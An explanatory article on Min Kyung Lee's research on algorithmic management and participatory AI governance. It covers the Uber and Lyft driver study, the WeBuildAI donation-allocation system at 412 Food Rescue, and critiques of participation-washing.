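# Min Kyung Lee on participatory and stakeholder-centered AI governance

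## What does Min Kyung Lee argue, and where has she argued it?

Min Kyung Lee is a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how those systems change what people do. She studies software that makes decisions about groups of people, such as which driver gets the next passenger or which charity gets a food donation. She argues that stakeholders, meaning anyone who runs, uses or is affected by such software, should help set its values and trade-offs. Giving stakeholders a part in designing, building or overseeing an AI system is called participatory AI. Its critics warn of participation-washing, in which an organisation presents a process as participatory although the participants have little influence or reward.

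Lee trained as an industrial designer in South Korea, earned a doctorate in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University in 2013, and stayed there as a researcher until the end of 2019. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), she joined the School of Information at the University of Texas at Austin as an assistant professor in January 2020. The university's page *Min Kyung Lee* now lists her as an associate professor, although the biography lower on the page still has her earlier title.

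Much of Lee's early research was on robots. One robot, Snackbot, delivered apples and cookies to people in an office building at Carnegie Mellon. Lee (2016) recalled in *Algorithmic Bosses, Robotic Colleagues* that office workers chatted more with one another when Snackbot was around, but they also compared how it treated them, and one woman felt jealous when it complimented somebody else. Snackbot served people one at a time, yet it changed relations within the group. Lee has since studied the same kind of effect in software that manages people.

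### The 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers

In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" for software that does a human manager's tasks, such as assigning, directing and rating work. Lee says on her website that she coined the term, and later researchers studying Uber credit it to the 2015 paper.

Uber and Lyft suited the study because their apps did three parts of a manager's job. They offered each ride to one driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept. They shaded areas of the map where high demand had raised fares ("surge pricing") to draw drivers there. They also tracked each driver's star rating from passengers and the share of ride requests the driver accepted. A driver whose figures fell too low could lose access to the platform.

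The researchers interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities, 19 of them part-time. They checked the drivers' accounts against interviews with 12 passengers, 128 posts from drivers' online forums, and 132 blog posts and other documents from the two companies.

Drivers cooperated more readily with assignments that made sense to them. One accepted a pickup 17 miles away because he could see that few other drivers were out. Another turned down a distant passenger because his map showed three nearer cars and he assumed the assignment was an error. The companies told drivers only that the closest car gets the request, but other factors counted too. One driver had learned that Lyft widened a driver's pickup area the longer they stayed online, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to keep his requests close. Drivers who didn't know to do this took the unprofitable trips or lowered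 their acceptance rate by refusing them.

More than half of the drivers did not respond to surge pricing. Surge areas could disappear before a driver arrived, some drivers thought the higher fares were unfair to passengers, and some drove mainly for the company. Drivers resented the evaluation system more. It treated all refused rides the same, even when women declined to pick up men without profile pictures at night. Drivers also said passengers gave them lower ratings because of traffic jams and surge prices.

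These findings rest on a small sample of volunteers who had been on the job for an average of five months. Company policy prevented interviews with the developers, so the study's account of how the apps work internally comes largely from drivers' inferences. The study is good evidence of how a badly explained system can lose the cooperation of the people it manages, but much weaker evidence of how common each reaction was.

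The paper also contains a result that fits poorly with Lee's later position. Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that drivers wanted little direct control over the assignment algorithm, or did not feel entitled to it. They suggested two reasons. Freedom over working hours may have made up for the loss of control, and most drivers had never known another system. One man who also drove a taxi did prefer the taxi system, where he could see all the requests and choose among them. The paper's remedies are accordingly modest. Lee and colleagues recommend that companies explain assignments, allow for valid exceptions and consider motives other than money, but they do not propose that drivers write the rules.

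Lee moved closer to that idea in a 2016 essay for *XRDS*, a magazine for computing students. It describes an experiment with Spliddit, a website that divides chores or goods by mathematically proven rules of fairness. Half of the groups divided their tasks through discussion and half through the website. Participants rated the website's divisions as less than fair about a third of the time, and they rated divisions they had discussed more highly. Some wanted equal shares to avoid jealousy, while others wanted to give something up for a person who cared more about it. The software didn't account for either preference, and Lee concluded that people construct fairness socially rather than mathematically. She ended by suggesting that algorithms might one day let workers make many managerial decisions themselves.

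### The argument for participation

Lee made the full argument three years later in *WeBuildAI* (2019), written with Kusbit and colleagues. They describe a system that a food charity's stakeholders used to build the algorithm that allocates its donations, but first they explain why they wanted such a system. Their topic is algorithmic governance, the use of algorithms to make or steer decisions that distribute benefits and burdens among people.

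Lee and her co-authors start from the point that an algorithm can only optimise what somebody has specified. One well-known definition of fairness requires treating similar people similarly, but a programmer cannot calculate which people count as similar. Two food pantries might be alike because they serve the same number of clients or because their clients are equally poor, and choosing between those measures is a moral decision.

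Even if people agreed on the definitions of fairness, an algorithm could not satisfy all of them at once, as researchers have shown. Fairness also often competes with efficiency. Somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and Lee and colleagues hold that there is no fundamentally right balance for an optimiser to find.

One community's view of fairness also doesn't carry over to the next. In an earlier study of Lee's, some groups wanted to assign tasks at random because that treated everyone equally. Others wanted to satisfy everyone's preferences to a similar degree, and still others wanted to consider working time as well. An algorithm can follow a reasonable principle of fairness and still seem unfair to the people subject to it because they don't share that principle.

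Their example from public life is software for setting school start times in Boston, whose designers wanted to reduce racial disparities. Lee and colleagues say that policymakers and developers overlooked important values and constraints of the people it would affect. The community objected, and the city never adopted the schedule. The case shows that a sincere attempt at fairness can fail without the community's consent. It is weaker evidence that participation would solve the problem, since almost any new schedule leaves some families worse off, and those families might have opposed it even if their neighbours had helped design it.

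All this establishes that somebody must choose, but that could be an elected council or a panel of experts. Two further claims support having stakeholders choose. The first is that, for certain problems, people know more about their own needs than any designer does. The second concerns legitimacy. In a democracy, institutions earn the consent of the governed partly by asking for their input, and Lee and her co-authors expect the same of institutions that govern by algorithm. They add that people who help create a service tend to trust it and use it more.

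The claim about legitimacy is ambiguous. The authors cite the sociologist Max Weber, for whom legitimacy is a kind of prestige that people give to those in authority. They also call a policy legitimate when people have good reason to support it. A policy can be legitimate in the first sense but not the second, because people sometimes trust a procedure that does not deserve it. Evidence that participants felt fairly treated therefore supports the first kind of legitimacy directly and the second only indirectly. Lee's other large study of 2019 produced this kind of evidence.

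### The 2019 experiment on procedural fairness

Psychologists distinguish distributive fairness, which concerns who gets what, from procedural fairness, which concerns how the decision is made and whether the people it affects have a say. Since the 1970s they have found that people may judge the same outcome fair or unfair depending on the procedure behind it. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) applied this research to algorithms, focusing on transparency and control. Transparency means explaining both the rules and the result. Control means both influence over the inputs and rules (process control) and the power to appeal or change the result (outcome control).

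They tested transparency and outcome control on 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which participants kept. Everyone first entered into Spliddit how much they valued each item. The algorithm then looked for the division with the highest product of the participants' scores. A person's score was the total value they had put on the items they received. This rule guards against leaving anyone with almost nothing, but it does not aim for equal scores. In a hypothetical group of three, it would prefer scores of 800, 600 and 300 (a product of 144 million) to scores of 500 each (125 million).

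Participants rated the fairness of the result on a seven-point scale three times: when they received it, after they saw an explanation of the rules and a table of everyone's preferences and items, and after a final phase in which they could change the division, first alone and then together. The researchers grouped participants by their first rating, counting only "fair" and "very fair" as fair.

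| Mean rating | At first | After explanation | After control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, first rated fair (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, first rated less fair (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Group's division, first rated fair (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's division, first rated less fair (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

Transparency had mixed effects. Some people accepted a disappointing share once they saw how little the others had wanted the same things. Others had been content until they saw in the table that somebody had done much better or worse. The 71 participants' mean rating of their own share fell from 5.38 to 5.19 after the explanation, then rose to 6.00 after the control phase.

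Lee and colleagues write that outcome control "universally improved perceived fairness". That is true between the second and third ratings. But between the first and third, only the people who had been dissatisfied gained, while the rest returned to about where they began. Part of that gain may also be a statistical artefact, because people selected for a low first rating tend to give a higher one next, whatever happens in between.

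Only 22% of the groups changed their division, but ratings also went up in the groups that didn't. One explanation is that people looked for a better division and learned that there was none, as 17 participants described. Another is that the control phase included a group discussion, which 45 participants said gave them a deeper understanding of what the others wanted. Because control and discussion always came together, and always came last, the experiment cannot separate the effect of being able to change the result from the effect of discussing it.

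Some of the results should worry anyone who wants to use such a procedure. Twelve participants came to blame themselves or the group, rather than the algorithm, for a result they disliked. Eleven found it hard to argue against the scores on the screen. In one group, a person wanted to give an item to somebody who valued it more, but the swap did not happen after a third member pointed out how far the giver's score would fall. The authors warn that letting people explore alternatives could create an illusion of fairness.

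The participants made a single low-stakes decision in a laboratory and had no hand in designing the algorithm. Lee's broader argument is about process control, but this experiment tested a right of appeal. It supports her view that explaining a decision to people without giving them any power over it can backfire, but it did not test what happens when people write the rules.

### Closed, mediated and direct governance

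Lee does not hold that every algorithm needs public participation. Lee and colleagues describe three levels of it, and they give conditions for each.

In closed governance, an institution designs the algorithm from its own data and assumptions. This is cheaper, and Lee and her co-authors concede that it is the right choice when a legitimate measure of success already exists. If the food charity had wanted only to shorten its volunteers' drives, it could have minimised travel time without consulting anyone. Closed design works best where people already trust the institution. Elsewhere, they may challenge the algorithm or refuse to use it.

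In mediated participation, stakeholders give their views through interviews or similar means, and designers interpret those views and decide, so the institution keeps full control of the design. In direct participation, people's input enters the algorithm itself, and the institution gives up some control. Lee and her co-authors recommend direct participation where an organisation depends on its stakeholders' trust and motivation, where a decision calls for a high degree of procedural fairness, or where a community already governs itself, as on the discussion site Reddit.

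They prefer the direct form because errors and biases can arise when developers turn people's opinions into code. Earlier researchers had collected opinions about fair algorithms in interviews and workshops, or through imaginary moral dilemmas, and had left that step to developers. Direct participation removes one layer of interpretation, although somebody still has to decide which questions to ask people and which facts the algorithm may consider.

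The conditions are practical, and most are written from the institution's point of view. Mediated participation is "most appropriate" when the organisation wants feedback without losing control, which reflects what a cautious employer would like more than what its workers are owed. By this test, a company whose workers cannot easily leave would have less reason to share power with them, because it needs their trust less. The authors' appeal to procedural fairness could address this problem, but they do not say which decisions require a high degree of it.

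### Articles and talks for a wider audience

Lee made a version of the argument to business readers in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. In *Algorithmic Management*, Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee (2023) tell managers that a narrow pursuit of efficiency can wear out workers, and that heavy surveillance also harms companies by damaging their reputations and increasing staff turnover. They call for "a more stakeholder-centered perspective" that balances efficiency against the interests of managers, workers and shareholders. They advise managers to explain algorithmic decisions, commission outside audits, analyse the effects on each group of stakeholders, and decide carefully which duties to delegate to software. Management carries out all of these steps, and workers appear as people whose interests a good manager weighs. The article proposes much less worker involvement than the direct participation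 Lee had proposed in 2019.

Lee's lecture titles have changed in the same way as her research. Her CV lists nine venues where she spoke on "Toward fair and trustworthy algorithms" in 2017 and 2018. By 2020 her usual title included the phrase "participatory and procedurally-fair AI", and in May 2022 she spoke at Oxford on "Participatory algorithmic management". On April 8, 2024 she gave a keynote at the University of Michigan on "Opportunities & challenges in participatory AI". Three days later she lectured at Princeton on engaging workers and policymakers to reimagine the future of work.

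Lee's audiences now include governments and unions. On July 19, 2024, she sat on a panel at an event of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the US president. She lists the event as "Open by Design: Participatory Algorithm for Equity and Inclusion". She also announced an invited talk for February 23, 2026 at the European Trade Union Institute, the research centre of Europe's trade union confederation. The shortest statement of her position is on her website, where she writes that participatory AI can "better align AI with stakeholder priorities" and help create just workplaces and cities.

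### Good Systems

Good Systems, a research programme on ethical AI at the University of Texas at Austin, has supported some of this work. The university began the programme in 2019 and planned to run it for eight years, and it is now near its end. Lee has been one of its many investigators, who come from across the university.

Lee lists four grants from the programme. In 2020 she led a $20,000 project with Virginia Brown on inclusive and trustworthy AI governance, and she was a co-investigator on a $192,000 project about AI, equity and homelessness in cities. Two larger projects, with $892,000 each, run from September 2021 to August 2027. She is a co-investigator with Craig Watkins and Chandra Bhat on "Designing AI to advance racial equity", and a senior team member on the other project, on disinformation. Watkins, Bhat, Lee and others also published a 2023 paper on racial disparities in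 pedestrian crashes.

Her largest American grants as a lead investigator in Austin have come from the National Science Foundation. It awarded $2 million to a project with gig workers that began in 2020, and another $2 million in 2023 to a project on designing air transport within cities together with the communities it would fly over.

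## How can people's values be turned into an algorithm?

Lee and colleagues tried direct participation at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops, restaurants and universities tell the charity when they have surplus food. A staff dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a homeless shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. Each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. Overall, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

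Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue unintentionally distributed donations unevenly because, when busy, they thought first of the places they had sent food to recently. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a similar skew in another programme, which finds food banks for rejected truckloads of food. 412 Food Rescue wanted an algorithm that would share donations more fairly and save its dispatchers time. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, and the staff were unsure how to balance fairness against distance.

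### What "fair" meant to the people involved

*A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) reports interviews with people from every group involved in the service. (The paper gives the number of interviewees as 31 but lists only 26.) Lizarondo worked for the charity. The interviewers showed people three ways to choose among organisations that were open and could use the food. The "efficient" method picked the nearest one, and the "equal" method picked one at random. The "equitable" method also picked at random but gave needier organisations better odds.

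Opinions differed between groups and within them. None of the four donors preferred equal chances, because they wanted their food to do the most good. Three of the five volunteers did, partly because they doubted that anyone could rank need. All five pantry clients chose need. Most staff of recipient organisations also favoured it in theory, but three of the five declined to rank the factors that would measure need. One didn't know who should come first, people who had gone hungry for ten years or people who had gone hungry for ten weeks.

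One volunteer, a Black woman in her sixties, objected to the nearest-first method because Black neighbourhoods were far from the donors, saying "again we are pushed out". Another didn't like taking her son to certain parts of the city, even when the drive was short.

Lee and colleagues saw two ways to handle such disagreement. Each donor could set a rule for their own donations, or everyone could build a common rule through a democratic process. WeBuildAI takes the second approach.

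### Building a model of one person

The researchers first chose the factors that the algorithm could consider. They kept those that the interviewees had mentioned most often and that had reliable data:

- the volunteer's travel time
- the number of clients the organisation serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- the neighbourhood's median income
- its poverty rate
- the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation
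- the number of donations it had received in three months
- whether the food was common (bread or produce) or uncommon (such as meat or dairy)

The list omits how quickly an organisation could hand out food, although this had also come up in the interviews. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation too, because participants might have used them to guess clients' race, age or gender. These decisions were reasonable, but the researchers made them, so participation in this first step was mediated, even though the system was meant to let people participate directly.

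In a one-hour session, each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients with randomly chosen characteristics and said which of the two should get a donation. From these answers a program estimated how much each factor mattered to that person. It assumed a linear formula:

utility = βᵀx

Here x is the list of a recipient's factor values and β is the list of the participant's weights. The formula multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. "Utility" means how much good the participant thinks the donation would do for society, not how much the participant would benefit.

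Since people are not perfectly consistent, the program used a model from psychology (the Thurstone–Mosteller model) that allows for random variation. On any one occasion, the utility a person perceives comes from a bell curve centred on βᵀx. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the person picks recipient a over recipient b is

P(a over b) = Φ((βᵀxₐ − βᵀx_b) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. Suppose somebody gives travel time a weight of −2 and poverty a weight of 3, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with travel time 0.2 and poverty 0.4 has a utility of 0.8. A more distant and poorer one, at 0.6 and 0.8, has a utility of 1.2. The model predicts that this person will choose the poorer pantry about 61% of the time. The program adjusts β until such predictions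 fit the person's real answers as closely as possible.

Lee and colleagues also tried more complicated models, including neural networks, but the linear one predicted people's choices best and was the easiest to explain. However, a linear model can only rate larger organisations as always better or always worse, and several participants favoured medium-sized ones. Adding squared terms captured that preference more faithfully but made predictions slightly less accurate overall, probably because each person had given so few answers. The researchers kept the linear version.

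A second method partly made up for this. Participants wrote their own scoring rules, assigning points to each factor, and tried them on a few pairs. Writing the rules made people examine their views. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, decided that size should not matter. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain their first model.

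Each participant then chose between the two models, which the researchers labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y". A researcher showed them graphs of both models and went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the trained model and five chose their handwritten rule. For the 14 people with complete data, the trained models matched their choices on 50 new pairs 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the handwritten rules. Guessing would score 50%. The trained models' accuracy varied widely between people, from 56% to 94%.

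Some participants did not choose a model on accuracy alone. One man who worked for a recipient organisation chose his own rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a trained model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should rest on principles and not on case-by-case reactions. One of the charity's decision-makers chose the trained model, although she found her own written rule appealing as an ideal. Her rule favoured poor, low-income areas, but her answers to the pairs put travel time first because the pairs made her think of daily operations.

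So the method of asking affected which values emerged. Neither of her models misrepresented her beliefs, and choosing between them was a policy decision. Her choice also counted for more than most people's because she was on the charity's staff.

### Voting on each donation

When a donation comes in, each individual model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The Borda rule combines the rankings by turning each position into points. With three organisations, the first in a model's ranking gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets none. With more organisations, first place earns more points. The organisation with the most points across all the models wins.

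Some models had more votes than others. All participants but one wanted a person's influence to depend on their role, and nearly all gave the most to the charity's staff, who knew the whole operation. Fourteen of 15 people, including the donors themselves, ranked donors last or joint last. The researchers averaged these opinions to set each group's share of 100 votes, then divided that share equally among the group's models.

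| Group | Votes for the group | Models | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |

One staff model therefore had about five times the influence of one recipient model. Suppose a staff model ranks three pantries A, B, C, and two recipient models rank them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 2 × 15.3 ≈ 30.7 points, all from the staff model. Pantry B gets 15.3 from the staff model and 2 × 3 from each recipient model, for a total of 27.3, so A wins. If a third recipient model agrees with the other two, B rises to 33.3 and wins.

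With equal votes, a single recipient model would have put B ahead. But the Borda rule reduces the staff's advantage, because B gets points as the staff model's second choice. If only first choices counted, it would take six recipient models to outvote one staff model.

The participants chose this arrangement for a sensible reason. But a process meant to share the charity's power gave nearly half the votes back to three of its employees. Recruiting more recipients would not have changed that, since they would have split the same 24 votes among more people.

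Lee and colleagues argue that nobody could gain much by building a dishonest model, because each model is used in many decisions that its owner can't foresee. This is convincing for any single donation, but over hundreds of donations a small pantry would benefit from a model that favours small pantries, whether or not its director meant to cheat.

The algorithm shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring organisations, and the dispatcher decides which one gets the food. Each organisation is listed with its Borda score and its average rank in each stakeholder group. The algorithm also highlights any factor on which an organisation is in the top 10%, such as a high poverty rate. Almost all participants were glad that a person would make the final choice. One staff member said that a computer would never know which place loves peaches and bakes pies with them. Seven people also wanted to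 see each group's first choice, because the twelve often included none of these first choices.

### Who took part, and what they thought of it

The charity's staff recruited participants by emailing their contacts, and the study paid $10 an hour. It began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, and 15 of them completed every individual session over a year. The other eight dropped out when their schedules or jobs changed, but the algorithm still counted their models' votes. Everyone was white except one Asian participant. Of the 16 who answered a survey about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree.

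None of the people who eat the food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients rarely know how the food reaches a pantry, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that staff at the recipient organisations could speak for them. The 2017 interviews cast some doubt on the last point. All the clients wanted food allocated by need, while several staff members were unwilling to rank need at all. One client had suggested a vote on which factors should count. The groups were tiny, but the interviews suggest that pantry staff and their clients can want different rules.

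The recipient organisations in the study were not typical either. One was an animal shelter, and five of the other seven served neighbourhoods with poverty rates of 20% or less, below the recipient average of 23%. None of the volunteers resembled the woman who had spoken up for Black neighbourhoods in 2017. Lee and her co-authors acknowledge the lack of diversity and say they planned to recruit minority participants and clients next.

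Those who did take part liked the process. All of them said that the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to see the charity more favourably, and some of these said they now understood how hard its decisions were. The staff also learned that they disagreed among themselves about the size of organisation to favour, and one realised that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed.

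One volunteer in her twenties, by contrast, trusted the charity less after she saw the average model for each group. The staff's model gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her, and she concluded that the charity's principles differed from her own. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it, although she wondered whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had. The charity lost some of her trust by being open, but the disagreement she saw was real, so it is hard to call this a fault in the process.

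The system's designers collected these reports by interviewing a small group of volunteers, and no comparison group used an algorithm built another way. One donor said he judged the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. Developers of a larger system could not rely on such trust, because most people would never meet them.

### The simulation

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one organisation gets them all.

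| | Algorithm | Human dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 42 | 68 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 20 | 59 |
| Median distance | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Median household income of the area served | $40,275 | $42,255 |

The algorithm spread donations much more evenly than the dispatchers had. The less-served half of the organisations received about 20% of the donations, up from about 5%. The shift towards poorer areas was smaller: poverty rates in the areas receiving donations were about three percentage points higher, and incomes about $2,000 lower. Choosing recipients at random produced a Gini index of 32, so an even spread alone is not hard to achieve. But the algorithm did better than the dispatchers on evenness, need and distance together.

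Lee and colleagues' simulation doesn't show that participatory design improved the algorithm's "distributive outcomes", as they write, because they did not test any serious algorithm designed without participants. A programmer could have written a rule that favours nearby organisations and those that have waited longest. Such a rule would also spread donations, since every organisation moves up the list while it waits. In the same year, Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019), another team with members from Carnegie Mellon and the charity, used 412 Food Rescue's operational data to develop a matching algorithm. They report that it "greatly improves the fairness of the current practice". Running both algorithms on the same donations would be a better test of what participation adds.

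The simulation also assumed that food would arrive. It excluded organisations that were closed or did not handle the type of food, but it could not test whether the rest would have accepted a donation that day, or whether a volunteer would have delivered it. Yuan and colleagues found that the location of a delivery affected whether anyone completed it. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025), written in partnership with 412 Food Rescue, warns that algorithms for notifying volunteers can leave some areas badly served. An allocation that looks fair in simulation could therefore turn out less fair in actual deliveries.

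### What Food Rescue Hero put into use

On her University of Texas at Austin website, Lee writes that the WeBuildAI algorithm "is adopted by Food Rescue Hero". Food Rescue Hero is a nonprofit that supplies software to food rescue organisations across North America, including 412 Food Rescue. In 2023 its partners used the platform to distribute 43.5 million pounds of food to almost 3,000 nonprofits.

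The tool appears to be "Suggested Nonprofits", which gives dispatchers a ranked list of recipients for each donation. Food Rescue Hero credits Lee and Jonathan Lynn with helping to identify the information that the choice of recipient should depend on. Lee advises Lynn, a doctoral student, according to UT Austin's page *Jonathan Lynn*. The tool first removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food. It then ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or have not received a donation recently.

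Food Rescue Hero describes a much simpler tool than WeBuildAI, with no mention of individual models or voting. It names only two ranking factors, distance and time since the last donation, which the charity's staff had weighted far above the rest in 2019. Donors, recipients and volunteers had tended to give poverty, income and food access about as much weight as those two. As described, the tool reflects the staff's priorities more closely than those of the other groups, and it leaves out the factors that the disappointed volunteer cared about most.

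Food Rescue Hero gives a practical reason for leaving out local food-insecurity data, which the research had identified as useful. The data do not cover all the places where its partners work, and it did not want a tool that worked better in some cities than in others. It hopes to add such data later. This does not fully explain the absence of poverty and income, which the 2019 algorithm took from the US census.

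The tool may still do a lot of good. Hannah Ridge, Food Rescue Hero's director of partner success, writes that sites in the lowest quarter for rescues received have doubled their number since the launch. She gives no counts, dates or comparison group, so the increase could be as small as from one delivery to two. Counts at sites selected for being unusually low would also tend to rise somewhat without the tool, and overall growth in donations could have contributed. A dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue says the tool helps experienced staff send food to newer and underserved nonprofits, which fits Ridge's claim but does not measure the effect.

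As Food Rescue Hero describes it, the tool is a case of what Lee defines as mediated participation, because the organisation decided how to use the stakeholders' views. In 2019, Lee and her co-authors said they would next deploy their system and study its long-term effects, but Lee's CV of November 2024 lists no paper on the deployment, and the news on her website up to February 2026 mentions none. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports on a tool in use at 412 Food Rescue, but that tool is for finding volunteers, not for choosing who gets the food.

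## Does taking part give workers and residents real power?

The people who built WeBuildAI's individual models influenced an algorithm, but the charity still decided whether to use it. Critics of participatory AI regard that arrangement as typical. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned researchers against participation-washing, which they had seen in older fields. International development agencies had used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes, and consultation in urban planning had often made unjust plans look legitimate.

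Sloane and colleagues argue that much participation in AI is unpaid labour. People label photographs when they solve a website's puzzle to prove they are human, supply traffic data to Google Maps as they travel, and rate their Uber drivers. Companies often use this work without consent or payment. Other participation is consultation, in which designers ask for people's views during a short project and then move on. When a city requires a workshop before issuing a permit, the workshop can become a performance in which the experts ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues contrast both kinds of participation with long partnerships that benefit the community as well as the designers, but they doubt that commercial AI can sustain such partnerships.

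Their reason is that software makes money by spreading to new places at little extra expense, whereas participation has to start again in each place. Food Rescue Hero had a version of this problem with its patchy food-insecurity data.

Sloane and colleagues argue from examples and do not estimate how common each kind of participation is. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues came closer in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They analysed 80 research papers on self-described participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions. Many researchers wanted to share more power but lacked the time or money, and some used other people or algorithms to stand in for those affected.

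Delgado and colleagues suggest asking what is "on the table". In projects based on voting, experts usually choose the options beforehand, and people who prefer something else cannot say so through their vote. WeBuildAI has this limitation because its participants could weigh poverty against travel time but never voted on whether the charity should have an algorithm.

Even so, WeBuildAI let people shape the model itself, which is uncommon. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found that people most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often helped develop or train the model. The catalogue includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it cannot show how many others only consult people.

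### Students, professors and admissions

Lee's later projects focused less on building an algorithm for an organisation to run. *Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023), which Lee co-wrote, used machine learning to help people discuss how a university had chosen its master's students. The researchers had 18 facts about each of 2,207 past applicants, including grades, test scores and work experience. They trained a linear model to predict the admissions committee's decisions, and it was 75–80% accurate. The model's weights roughly showed participants what past committees had rewarded.

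Seven professors and nine students took part in separate online sessions of two to two and a half hours. Each person chose which facts an admissions model should consider. Each group then debated the choices and settled on a shared list, usually by majority, with the facilitator breaking ties. The software trained one model on each person's list and another on the group's. Participants could look up anonymised applicants and see where the models' outputs differed from the committee's decisions.

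The students and professors disagreed about how many "false positives" the model should produce, meaning applicants it accepted although the committee had rejected them. Nearly all the students preferred more, and one thought these errors might correct for bias in the old decisions. The professors preferred fewer, and one worried about admitting somebody who could not succeed. One student argued that accepting an "unqualified" applicant would not harm anybody else, but places are limited, so each extra acceptance leaves one fewer for other applicants.

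The university had no data to show whether the committee's decisions had been right, because it did not record every graduate's job and did not know what happened to the people it rejected. A model trained on those decisions could therefore show only whether someone resembled the students the university had accepted in the past.

Students do not sit on the admissions committee, so the professors kept the final decision. Zhang and colleagues held separate sessions for students and professors because some of the students might later take a participating professor's course. This protected the students, but it also meant the professors never had to respond to them. The researchers suggest that future projects could bring the groups together or weight their views by vote, as WeBuildAI did. They report no change to real admissions.

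Being in the session did not guarantee a say, even for the professors. One was hurt when a colleague defended using a standardised test that she thought disadvantaged Indigenous applicants. She looked away from the screen and told the researchers only afterwards. Another declined to explore parts of the software because it made her feel stupid. The researchers acknowledge that rejected applicants, who had the most obvious reason to object to past decisions, were absent.

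The study helped people question the system in ways its designers had not planned. One professor called prediction "exactly the wrong approach" and wanted software that summarised applications for overworked reviewers. Students proposed using a model to alert reviewers to their own biases, and asked for more outreach, mentoring and funding. All participants opposed fully automated admissions. They could propose more than the people at 412 Food Rescue could, but nobody was obliged to act on their proposals.

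### Drivers and their own data

Lee's work with gig workers started from a different position, because the company that managed the workers was not a partner. In *Stakeholder-Centered AI Design*, Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2023) partnered with a co-founder of the Independent Drivers Guild of Illinois, whom they paid as an adviser. He suggested a tool for planning a driver's week and told the researchers about Chicago's public records of rideshare trips. He therefore influenced what the project was about as well as how it was done, which is more than most consulted stakeholders can do.

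The researchers recruited 12 Uber drivers in Chicago, who downloaded their own trip records from Uber. From these the researchers made "data probes", interactive charts meant to help people recall and explain what they do. Each driver saw an animation of one day's trips, a map, a calendar and an hourly earnings chart, with matching citywide charts for all but the animation. A two-hour session ended with the planner, which estimated weekly trips from a simple formula:

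trips = (60 / average trip length in minutes) × share of time with a passenger × hours worked

Suppose a driver works 40 hours a week, has a passenger 55% of the time and averages 15 minutes a trip. The planner would predict 88 trips. At an average fare of $12, that makes $1,056 before costs.

Some drivers learned that they had misjudged their own work habits. One thought he had worked 15 days in June, but the calendar showed 25. Another called Sundays family days and found that he had worked on half of them. But most drivers did not change their plans. They already knew that late nights and certain neighbourhoods paid well, and they avoided them because they feared carjackings or had to look after relatives. A planner that maximised earnings would have given them advice they had good reasons to ignore.

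Other plans were impossible because Uber chose the trips. Several drivers complained that the app kept sending them where they did not want to go, and one said the animation proved "this isn't my imagination". The same driver had learned not to chase surge pricing, which he considered a bait and switch.

In 2015, Lee was surprised that drivers wanted little control over Uber's and Lyft's assignment algorithms. The Chicago drivers, however, brought up unfair algorithmic management without being asked. This difference may be due as much to who took part as to any change in the apps. Most of the drivers in 2015 were part-time and fairly new to the job. In Chicago, 11 of the 12 had done gig work for at least two years, and ten needed the money for basic expenses. People who depend on a system and know it well may care more about who controls it.

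The charts could support a driver's suspicion but not prove it, because an unwelcome trip might reflect either a deliberate tactic or where passengers wanted to go. Telling these apart would require records from many drivers, including the trips Uber had offered to others. The city's public data do not identify individual drivers, and anyone who also drove for Lyft had gaps in their record. Uber was the only rideshare company the researchers found that made it easy for drivers to download their data. Drivers in the European Union have a legal right to their data, but in Chicago the project depended on Uber's policy.

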